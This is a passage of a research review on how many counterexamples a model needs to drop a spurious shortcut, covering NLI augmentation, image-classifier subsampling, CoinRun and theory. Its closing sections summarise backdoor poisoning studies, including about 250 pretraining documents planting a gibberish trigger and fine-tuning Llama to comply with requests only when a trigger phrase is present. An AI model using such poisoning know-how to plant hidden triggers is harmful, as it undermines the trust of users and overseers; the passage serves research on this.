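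The disadvantage is that the model can get worse at its original task, because the tuning data contain nothing to maintain that ability. Liu and colleagues tuned BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, on passages with a misleading sentence at the end. With 400 examples it closed more than 60% of the gap, but its performance on the original test set fell by 7%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for a large RoBERTa model that draws inferences from tables. Tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on altered examples and reduced it on the original ones.

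The low numbers in the last two rows of the table are also somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates for each number of tuning examples and reported the one with the best accuracy on the challenge set. Tuning also did little for some problems. With up to 1,000 examples, neither of their two MNLI models improved much on misspelled words.

### Did the models drop the shortcut or learn exceptions?

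A model can do well on a challenge set by learning something specific to that set. All the negation examples contain the phrase "and false is not true", so ESIM may have learned to ignore that phrase without changing how it treats other negations. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about "more than" and "less than" give the right answer for 82% of the number examples, so ESIM probably didn't learn arithmetic from 100 of them. BiDAF could have learned to ignore the last sentence of each passage.

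McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some sentence templates out of the added data. They ran five experiments per model, with six of the 30 templates left out each time. For six constructions, they left out the implied and the non-implied version together, which makes it possible to tell real progress from a new habit of answering "no". These are BERT's results, before any augmentation and after adding the other 24 templates:

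| Construction left out | Accuracy when not implied | Accuracy when implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("Probably the artists saw the authors") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
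| Clause after a word like "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

In the first three rows, BERT seems to have dropped the shortcut. It could tell "probably" from "certainly" in this position without any added examples of either. The 100% for clauses after "unless" is misleading, because BERT also rejected almost every clause after "because". It had switched from answering "yes" to answering "no" for the whole construction. For main clauses, it mostly kept the shortcut.

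Across all 15 non-implied templates, BERT averaged 56% when the tested template was missing from the added data, up from 12% with no augmentation. ESIM averaged only 35%. Yet both models scored at least 99% on every part of HANS when the added data covered all the templates, so a near-perfect score on familiar templates is weak evidence that a model has dropped the shortcut. The test on comparatives, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", supports this, because BERT improved a lot on short sentences but little on long ones. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to most HANS sentences being short.

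Min and colleagues' swaps also helped BERT with other constructions. With 1,215 swaps, its accuracy on pairs where the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis rose from 33% to 83% for relative clauses, from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 45% to 81% for conjunctions. It rose only from 5% to 23% when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, as in "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much about syntax in pretraining, but that MNLI contains too few examples that show why syntax matters for the task. On this view, a few hundred pairs are enough because they only have to teach BERT to use the syntax it already represents.

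Some of the gain still came from a general shift towards "no", since accuracy on implied overlap pairs fell to 77%. A mixed set of 405 pairs, about half swaps and half passives, avoided most of this loss. It included some implied passives, for which "yes" was the right answer. With this set, BERT got 64% on non-implied overlap pairs and 92% on implied ones, compared with 71% and 77% for 405 swaps. The mixed set had the better average with about half as many swaps.

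Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested how well fine-tuning generalises to sentences that are more complex or contain different numbers. They used BERT trained on MNLI and generated hundreds of variations of each source sentence. One task was to recognise that "There are 3 apples on the table" implies "There are more than 2 apples on the table". BERT failed to generalise to other ranges of numbers. In a second task, which compares sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", BERT could handle complex sentences only after training on a fairly wide variety of them.

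All HANS pairs have full word overlap, so HANS can't test whether a model recognises implication without it. Jha and colleagues classify the augmentation of Min and colleagues as shortcut-only. In Jha and colleagues' artificial task, shortcut-only examples barely improved accuracy on intended-only examples. BERT may do better on intended-only examples because of its pretraining, but the results above don't test this.

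### Counterexamples already in the data

Models also learn from counterexamples that happen to be in a dataset. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counted 727 pairs in MNLI with full word overlap in which the first sentence does not imply the second, about 0.2% of the dataset. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently. In QQP, Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs of questions that have the same words but are not paraphrases, or 0.07% of the dataset.

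Without any added pairs, the large version of RoBERTa scored 77% on HANS overall. Half the pairs in HANS are implied, so always answering "yes" would score 50%, and RoBERTa must have been right on at least 54% of the non-implied pairs. The smaller BERT model scored 62.5%, and the same network without pretraining scored 50%.

To see where this accuracy came from, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-implied pairs in MNLI by word overlap and removed those with the most. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to 50% on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. So pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, rather than teaching them to avoid the shortcut in advance. The 6.4% is presumably a share of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs. If so, pairs with partial overlap probably helped too, and k has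 no precise value in a natural dataset.

Longer training made the same counterexamples more effective. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This matches the exact solution for gradient descent, in which extra training time can make up for a small k. Min and colleagues trained for three epochs, so they might have needed fewer swaps if they had trained for ten.

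The 247 counterexamples in QQP had much less effect. BERT got 36% accuracy on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have done nearly as well. Tu and colleagues think these pairs are harder to learn from. When they trained models on about 12,000 HANS pairs, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex syntax.

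Training BERT on QQP together with related tasks, including MNLI, raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36% to 46%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of QQP's counterexamples, accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 44% after they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the benefit of the extra tasks therefore depended on about 0.06% of QQP, which suggests that training on related tasks can lower c without new counterexamples.

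### Larger and newer models

These experiments used models from 2020 or earlier. The largest were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with roughly 340 million parameters. Some recent work still uses models of that generation. *UNMASK* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS for the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa after rebalancing existing MNLI examples. It adds no new counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many are needed.

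*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* covers Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one instruction-following task, the models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. When the share of training data with the spurious feature rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 35.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model was not obviously more robust. But the data without the spurious feature weren't counterexamples, so the experiment can't show how many counterexamples a large model needs. Given the effect of pretraining on smaller models, the largest model might well need far fewer than 405 swaps.

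## What happens when agreeing examples are added or removed and counterexamples stay fixed?

The experiments on English sentences varied the number of counterexamples, k, and barely changed the training-set size, N. Research on image classifiers has come closer to varying N while holding k fixed, by discarding most of the agreeing examples, keeping the counterexamples and retraining. This usually helps, though how much depends heavily on the model and the training procedure. Under a strict count rule it shouldn't help, because the number of counterexamples needed would be the same for any training-set size.

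### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of this work uses Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, and CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour. The makers of Waterbirds cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. The training sets contain these groups:

| Dataset | Group | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
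| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table seems to swap land and water for Waterbirds, since waterbirds on land are the smallest group in other papers.

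Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, or 5% of the training set. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour well only for men, 98% of whom aren't blond. Most of the women aren't blond either, so a model that called every woman blond would be wrong about most of them. The relevant counterexamples are therefore the 1,387 blond men, who contradict the rule "men aren't blond".

Papers on these datasets report the error on whichever group the model handles worst. This worst-group error is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy.

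### Why large models memorise the counterexamples

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, asked what happens to worst-group error as models grow. They used reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example so that all four groups contribute equally to the total. On CelebA they trained ResNet-10 image classifiers of different widths. On Waterbirds they trained logistic regressions on different numbers of random features, which they computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network. (This is closer to retraining a network's last layer than to training a whole network.)

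Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error:

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most of those in the test set, so they must have memorised the ones they trained on. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds.

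To find out which properties of the data cause this, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial task with 3,000 training examples, 300 of them counterexamples. Each example had 100 noisy copies of the intended feature and 100 much cleaner copies of the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the shortcut was replaced with noise or when half of the examples were counterexamples, and they did worse as the share of agreeing examples rose. But the training set stayed at 3,000 examples, so these results can't separate the count rule from the share rule.

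The proposed explanation is that a model that fits all of its training data has to memorise every example its main rule gets wrong, and training favours solutions that memorise less. In the artificial task, averaging the 100 noisy copies of the intended feature still gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on that feature would have to memorise roughly 480 of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut has so little noise that a model relying on it would have to memorise only the 300 counterexamples. With 1,500 counterexamples, relying on the shortcut would require more memorisation than relying on the intended feature.

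If someone adds 27,000 agreeing examples to the original 3,000, the shortcut still requires memorising 300 examples, but the intended feature requires memorising about 4,800. The number of counterexamples needed to make the intended feature require less memorising than the shortcut grows tenfold with the training set, so a is 1.

This result depends on the noise in the intended feature. If the intended feature were always right and easy to read, a model using it would have nothing to memorise at any N. Similarly, in the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, extra agreeing examples do harm because the intended feature alone can't fit them with small weights.

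### What the theorem requires

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this argument for linear models. Each input contains one number for the intended feature, one for the shortcut and many random numbers that the model can use to memorise. The max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability, if

- there are at least 2,000 agreeing examples for every counterexample,
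- there are at least 100 counterexamples,
- the noise in the intended feature has a variance of at least 1,
- the noise in the shortcut has a variance of at most 1 / (16 ln(100 × the number of agreeing examples)),
- the random inputs are not too large (the square of their overall length is at most about the number of agreeing examples divided by 360,000), and
- there are enough random inputs.

The first two conditions require at least 100 counterexamples but set no maximum, so however many someone collects, the classifier fails once the agreeing examples outnumber them by 2,000 to 1. The number of counterexamples must therefore exceed about 500 in a training set of 1,000,000 examples and about 5,000 in one of 10,000,000. This lower limit grows in proportion to the training set, so no fixed number is enough for every size.

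Puli and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the budget, and theirs hardly changed with N when the number of inputs was fixed. The two theorems are compatible because Puli and colleagues assume an intended feature that always equals the label, whereas Sagawa and colleagues assume a noisy one. Real features are probably closer to the noisy case, since some photographs of waterbirds are dark or blurred.

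However, the theorem doesn't rule out that a fixed number of counterexamples is enough for a model of fixed size. The number of random inputs the theorem requires can depend on the size of the training set, so the model may have to grow with the data. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that without any random inputs, and with unlimited data, a reweighted model can have a worst-group error below 25% even when only one example in 2,001 is a counterexample. Such a model can't memorise the upweighted counterexamples, so it has to get them right in some other way.

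### Throwing away agreeing examples

If a large model adopts the shortcut because it would otherwise have to memorise the agreeing examples, removing those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues used subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one. This kept 3.4% of the CelebA data, with 1,387 images in each group, and 4.7% of the Waterbirds data, with 56 in each group.

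Large models trained on these small sets did well. On CelebA, a wide network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. Among the reweighted models trained on the full data, the narrowest did best, with a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Ordinary training on the full data gave a worst-group error above 50%, although the training set contained the same 1,387 blond men.

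This result may not refute the count rule, because subsampling changes more than N. It also raises the share of blond people in the training set from 15% to half, so a model would call more people blond even if its use of gender stayed the same. That alone would lower the error on blond men.

The length of training changed too. Sagawa and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the full data and 500 on the subsampled data, in batches of 128. The next table shows what this means for each blond man, along with two other ways in which they could have set up the comparison:

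| Training set | Epochs | Updates | Times the model sees each blond man | Blond men per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full (162,770 images) | 50 | 63,600 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Subsampled (5,548 images), as they ran it | 500 | 22,000 | 500 | 32 |
| Subsampled, same epochs as full | 50 | 2,200 | 50 | 32 |
| Subsampled, same updates as full | About 1,450 | 63,600 | About 1,450 | 32 |

No choice of training length equalizes both the number of updates and how often the model sees each counterexample. Training for the same number of epochs takes 29 times as many updates on the larger set, while training for the same number of updates shows the model each counterexample 29 times as often on the smaller set.

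Reweighting the full dataset gave blond men a quarter of the total weight, as subsampling did, and also balanced blond and non-blond people. Reweighted training lasted longer, at 63,600 updates compared with 22,000 for subsampled training. Large reweighted models still had a worst-group error of over 60%, compared with 15.1% for subsampled ones. If the full dataset did harm only by giving blond men too little influence on the updates, the two errors should have been about the same. So the extra images seem to do harm because the model fits them, as the memorisation argument predicts.

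However, these large models were trained with only a weak penalty on large weights. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty 1,000 times as strong, the models no longer fitted all the training data, and reweighting gave a much lower worst-group error than before. Ordinary training on the full data still did poorly at every penalty strength they tried, and subsampling still did well. A stronger penalty can therefore remove much of the harm from extra agreeing examples, but only when combined with reweighting.

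### Discarding data with well-tuned models

The gain is much smaller compared with a carefully tuned model. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method, with five runs of each. They used larger pretrained networks (ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text) and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Ordinary training on all of CelebA then reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, an error of about 20% rather than over 50%.

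They also tested a milder kind of subsampling, which balances only the classes (for example, as many landbirds as waterbirds) and ignores the shortcut. They introduced it as a method for people who don't have labels for the shortcut. Together with their group counts, though, it provides something close to a test of the count rule:

| Dataset | Training set | N | Counterexamples | Share | Worst-group accuracy |
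| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Everything | 4,795 | 240 | 5% | 85.5% |
| Waterbirds | Classes balanced | 2,226 | About 112 | 5% | 82.4% |
| Waterbirds | Groups balanced | 224 | 112 | 50% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Everything | 162,770 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Classes balanced | 48,534 | 1,387 | 2.9% | 79.9% |
| CelebA | Groups balanced | 5,548 | 1,387 | 25% | 85.6% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. Balancing the classes in Waterbirds keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and, by coincidence, an average of 56 landbirds on water. Balancing the groups also keeps 56 of each. Both training sets therefore have about 112 counterexamples and balanced classes, but the first has about 2,100 agreeing examples and the second has 112. Worst-group accuracy is 82.4% with the larger set and 89.1% with the smaller one, and the standard deviations over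 five runs are below two points. If the target is a worst-group error of 11%, then 112 counterexamples are enough at N = 224 but not at N = 2,226. This contradicts a strict count rule, so a must be above 0 over this range.

Too little exposure to the counterexamples probably doesn't explain why the model trained on the larger set did worse. Its best run lasted about 320 epochs, compared with about 175 for the smaller set, so it saw each counterexample more often. However, Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the larger set because that rate worked best there.

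The first two rows have the same share of counterexamples, but the larger set has twice as many. Its accuracy is about three points higher, so the share isn't all that matters either. This comparison is weaker because the full dataset has more examples of almost everything, and its classes are unbalanced.

In CelebA, balancing the classes removed 70% of the training set, all of it people who aren't blond, and accuracy barely changed. This fits the count rule, because the number of blond men stayed the same. But accuracy rose by about six points when blond women were also removed, which raised blond men's share of blond people from 6% in the first two CelebA rows to 50% in the third. The model may respond more to the counterexamples' share of their own class than to their share of the whole training set. With standard deviations of two to four points, these results can't settle that.

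Subsampling groups also helped on two text datasets. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 71.8%. On MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut for "contradiction", it raised accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.9%, although it discarded about 96% of the pairs. Idrissi and colleagues note that negation words help with only a small part of MNLI, so a model needs other features anyway and loses a lot when most of the data are removed.

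In all of these comparisons, removing agreeing examples makes the shortcut less predictive of the label but also leaves fewer examples for learning the intended feature. The net gain is the difference between these two effects, so a small gain, as on MNLI, is weak evidence that dilution is harmless.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Idrissi and colleagues also compared the methods using only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping. These are averages over the four datasets:

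| Method | Best tuned accuracy | Weak weight decay, no early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on everything | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighted groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampled groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Reweighting was nearly as good as subsampling with good tuning, but the gap grew to about 11 points without it. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the two methods have similar effects when training stops early. Their version of reweighting fills each batch with equal numbers from every group, so after a few epochs the model has seen each counterexample many times but has not yet seen some agreeing examples. With longer training, it eventually sees all the agreeing examples and has to fit them.

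So the harm from extra agreeing examples depends on how long a model is trained, as well as on the dataset. In a budget experiment, someone who trains every model until it fits all of its data would probably find a larger a than someone who stops early. But stopping early requires a way to choose when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, the average worst-group accuracy of each method fell by 10 to 24 points. Bombari and Mondelli prove that learning a spurious correlation can reduce the error on test data from the same source as the training data, which helps explain why average accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop.

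### Why the tails of the data matter

Standard learning theory can't easily explain how throwing away data could help. With fewer examples, more classifiers fit the training set perfectly, so the worst of them can't be any better than before. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, instead study only the max-margin classifier.

Their simplest case has two classes on a line, with many examples in the left class and few in the right. The max-margin classifier puts its threshold halfway between the rightmost example on the left and the leftmost example on the right. If both classes follow a bell curve, a larger sample contains more extreme examples. The large class therefore reaches further into the middle and pushes the threshold towards the small class, which then suffers more errors. With samples of p and m examples, the threshold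 moves by about

½ × (U(p) − U(m)),

where U(n) is the value that one example in n exceeds. With 100 examples in each class, the threshold doesn't move. With 100 in the small class and 10,000 in the large one, it moves by about 0.7 standard deviations, and with 1,000,000 in the large one, by about 1.2.

Treating the small class as the counterexamples gives a value of *a* for this case. When the large class grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, the small class must grow from 100 to about 2,600 to keep the shift at 0.7, so *a* is about 0.7. It gets closer to 1 as the samples grow further. If the data have a hard edge, as in a uniform distribution, both classes soon reach their edges. More data then make almost no difference, and *a* is 0.

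Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for balanced classes that contain groups of unequal size, where the extra examples tilt the classifier instead of shifting it. They attribute the effect to "heavy tails" in their abstract, but their theorems cover bell curves, which have fairly light tails. The theorems also require the classes to be far enough apart for a perfect fit, so for bell curves the distance between classes has to grow with the sample size.

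As with the geometric skew, extra agreeing examples should therefore do less harm in artificial tasks, where the examples are very similar, than in sets of photographs or natural sentences.

### A smaller training set chosen without group labels

Subsampling groups requires knowing which examples are counterexamples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) choose a subset without this information by estimating how hard the shortcut and the intended feature are to learn in each example. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The selection changes which counterexamples remain and how many, so this isn't a test with k fixed, but it adds to the evidence that a model can do better with far less data.

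They also derive a condition for when a network learns the shortcut first:

strength of the shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature,

where α is the share of agreeing examples. If the shortcut is twice as strong, the network learns it first unless counterexamples make up at least 25% of the training set. N doesn't appear in the condition, so the start of training follows the share rule. A network can still unlearn the shortcut later, which is why this doesn't determine the budget.

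### More data with the same mixture

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues report an experiment that enlarges the training set but keeps the mixture the same. It uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut for the label. They tested models on digits for which the relation between colour and label had changed:

| Training images | Ordinary training | Training on grey images | Difference |
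| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 69.0% | 82.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 3 points |

Zhou and colleagues don't state how many counterexamples each set contains, but they kept the setting that controls how often colour and label disagree, so the number of counterexamples should have roughly quadrupled along with the training set. Their result therefore doesn't show that a larger training set makes a fixed number of counterexamples more effective.

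A model limited to grey images gained 11 points from the extra data, presumably because it learned the shapes better. A model trained in the ordinary way gained 21 points, so about 10 of them may come from relying less on colour. This is some evidence against a strict share rule, and it agrees with what Marty and colleagues found on a similar task. But learning the shapes better might itself make a model rely less on colour.

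Zhou and colleagues report a similar trend for Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy under ordinary training rose from 62% with 1,000 images to 74% with 5,000 and 79% with 10,000 or more. The standard training set has only 4,795 images, and they don't explain where the additional images came from, so this result deserves less weight.

In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) trained classifiers on Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, with 100 positive images and a growing number of negative ones. The shortcut was the hospital an image came from. One hospital supplied 90% of the positive images but only 10% of the negative ones, so the number of positive counterexamples stayed at 10 while the number of negative counterexamples grew. Average accuracy over the groups rose as they added a moderate number of negative images, then fell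 when there were 30 for every positive one.

The number of positive counterexamples stayed at 10, but a tenth of the added images were negative counterexamples, whose number rose from 10 to 300. Counterexamples therefore made up 10% of the training set at every size. The early improvement shows that adding images from the larger class can help when some of them are counterexamples. Hackstein and Bender attribute the later fall to the imbalance between the classes, but it could also come from dilution of the 10 positive counterexamples.

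### Moved coins in CoinRun

Agents that learn by trial and error can also adopt shortcuts. In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the far end of the level, so an agent can get the reward just by running to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this less common.

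The end of the level is the shortcut here, and a level with a moved coin is a potential counterexample. The budget is the share of levels with a moved coin that brings the agent's failure rate below a stated threshold. Converting this share into a number of counterexamples requires deciding whether N counts different levels or attempts. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 different levels, 2% of which have a moved coin, and plays each level ten times. It then has 2,000 different counterexamples but encounters a counterexample 20,000 times. Training for twice as long doubles the number of encounters but leaves the number of different counterexamples unchanged. If the game instead generates a new level for every attempt, the two numbers are equal and both grow with the length of training.

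A test of the count rule would keep, say, 500 levels with a moved coin and increase the number of ordinary levels from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The experimenter would also have to choose whether to fix the agent's total number of attempts or its number of attempts per level, which is the same choice as between equal updates and equal epochs.

Counterexamples are harder to count in CoinRun than in a set of photographs. If a moved coin lies on the way to the end, an agent that just runs to the end collects it anyway, and the level provides no evidence against the shortcut. If the coin is somewhere the agent never goes, the agent learns only that reaching the end brought no reward. It learns most from levels where it happens to touch a coin off its usual route, and how often that happens depends on how much it explores.

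## Is the number of examples that teaches a new false cue independent of training-set size?

Researchers have tested how few examples make a network adopt a cue it would otherwise ignore, and the number hardly changes over a wide range of training-set sizes. This gives some support to the count rule, but teaching a cue differs from removing a shortcut in ways that affect the exponent a. Below, a cue example is a training example that contains the new cue, and ordinary examples are all the others.

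### A few images among 60,000

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) mentions a classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to every picture with a pink background.

To measure how easily this happens, they added a pattern to some training images of one class. They added it to between 0 and 5,000 images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), which have 60,000 training images each, and to at most 1,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They didn't change any labels, so the networks didn't need the pattern to classify the training images correctly.

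Their measure, the spurious score, is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 1 divided by the number of classes (0.1 for ten classes). For example, if a network gives a picture of a seven a 2% probability of being a zero without the pattern and 15% with it, the picture counts towards the score, even if the network still classifies it as a seven.

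With the brightest pattern, random noise over the whole image, three cue examples raised the score significantly in all six tested combinations of dataset and target class. More examples were needed to cause errors, as accuracy on test images of other classes with the pattern added started to fall further at around 10 to 100 cue examples. As with counterexamples, the number needed depends on the error level.

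The number of examples needed also depends heavily on the pattern. Across the seven patterns Yang and colleagues tested, the correlation between how much a pattern changed the image and its average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on larger features. Small patterns in a corner were harder to learn. Fully connected networks could learn one of these from fewer than 100 examples, but the larger image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 barely learned it.

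A few examples can also teach a network natural cues. In a dataset of objects photographed in different contexts, such as autumn or water, they removed one context from the training set and then put back a few images of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make a pretrained ResNet-50 assign significantly more images of other classes in that context to that class.

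Weight decay and random noise in the input both lowered the spurious score, and at the right strength they did little harm to ordinary accuracy. Neither completely prevented the networks from learning the cue. In the illustration of average losses, a penalty on large weights instead favors the shortcut by making counterexamples less effective. In both cases, the penalty works against whichever rule only a few examples support.

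These 2022 results on small image models show that c can be tiny for a conspicuous cue. They provide no estimate of a, because the parts of the experiment that vary the number of cue examples keep the size of each training set fixed.

### About 250 documents in language-model pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the training-set size in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They ran each combination three times,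 which produced 72 models.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the false cue and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard training set. The effect was also similarly strong across model sizes and appeared at similar stages of training.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They varied the number of cue examples per batch and how often such batches occurred, so that cue examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data. How often the model switched after the phrase depended mainly on how many cue examples it had trained on. When they put many cue examples in the same batch, the model needed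 more in total, possibly because fewer updates included them.

They found much the same when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 cue examples each time. One can work out roughly which values of a are compatible with these results:

| Experiment | Growth in training data | Cue examples needed | Possible values of a |
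| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, all model sizes | 43-fold | More than 100, at most 250 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Pretraining, same model size | 4-fold | More than 100, at most 250 | −0.66 to 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100-fold | About 50 to 90 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

The share rule (a = 1) is outside all three ranges. But the second row is much less informative than the first, and in the first row the larger training sets were used to train larger models. If larger models learn from fewer examples, this could offset some of the dilution in larger training sets. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that both effects may be present. The fine-tuning result avoids this problem because the model stayed the same, and it is the best evidence that a is near 0.

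They also fitted formulas to the success rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of cue examples needed grows roughly as log log N, where N is the training-set size. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. For Pythia, the best formula doesn't contain N. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so extrapolating to much larger training sets would be unwise.

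### Order, learning rate and the kind of ordinary data

The number of cue examples needed stays the same only if the training procedure does. With 1,000 training examples, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. Increasing the training data a hundredfold changed it much less.

The order of the training examples also matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with certain requests only when they contained a phrase. When the cue examples were mixed in at random, the size of the set made little difference between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. When they all came first, the ordinary examples that followed eventually removed the behaviour almost completely. When they all came last, the model needed more cue examples after 10,000 ordinary examples than after 1,000, so the number did grow with the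 training set. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Pythia, by contrast, learned the cue from the same number of batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining.

The Llama experiment is also a weaker test of dilution than its hundredfold range suggests. For every cue example, the training set contained one similar request without the phrase, which the model was supposed to refuse. The rest were unrelated instructions, so cue examples always made up half of the examples relevant to the behaviour. Adding more unrelated instructions is like adding a million sentence pairs without word overlap to MNLI. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, by contrast, the ordinary examples were questions with English answers, so each reinforced the habit of answering in English that the cue examples had to override.

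### Later work

*SilentCall* (2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that learning the cue depended on the number of cue examples and not on their share of the training data. However, the amount of ordinary data varied only about fourfold across these runs.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that when part of the pretraining data is corrupt, the loss of quality on ordinary text grows approximately as a power of the corrupted share. This is compatible with a near-constant number of examples being enough to teach a cue, because a cue affects only the rare inputs that contain it, while quality on ordinary text depends on everything the model has learned.

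Adding correctly labelled training images that lack a false cue can make a network rely on the cue more. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues took a network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, this rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

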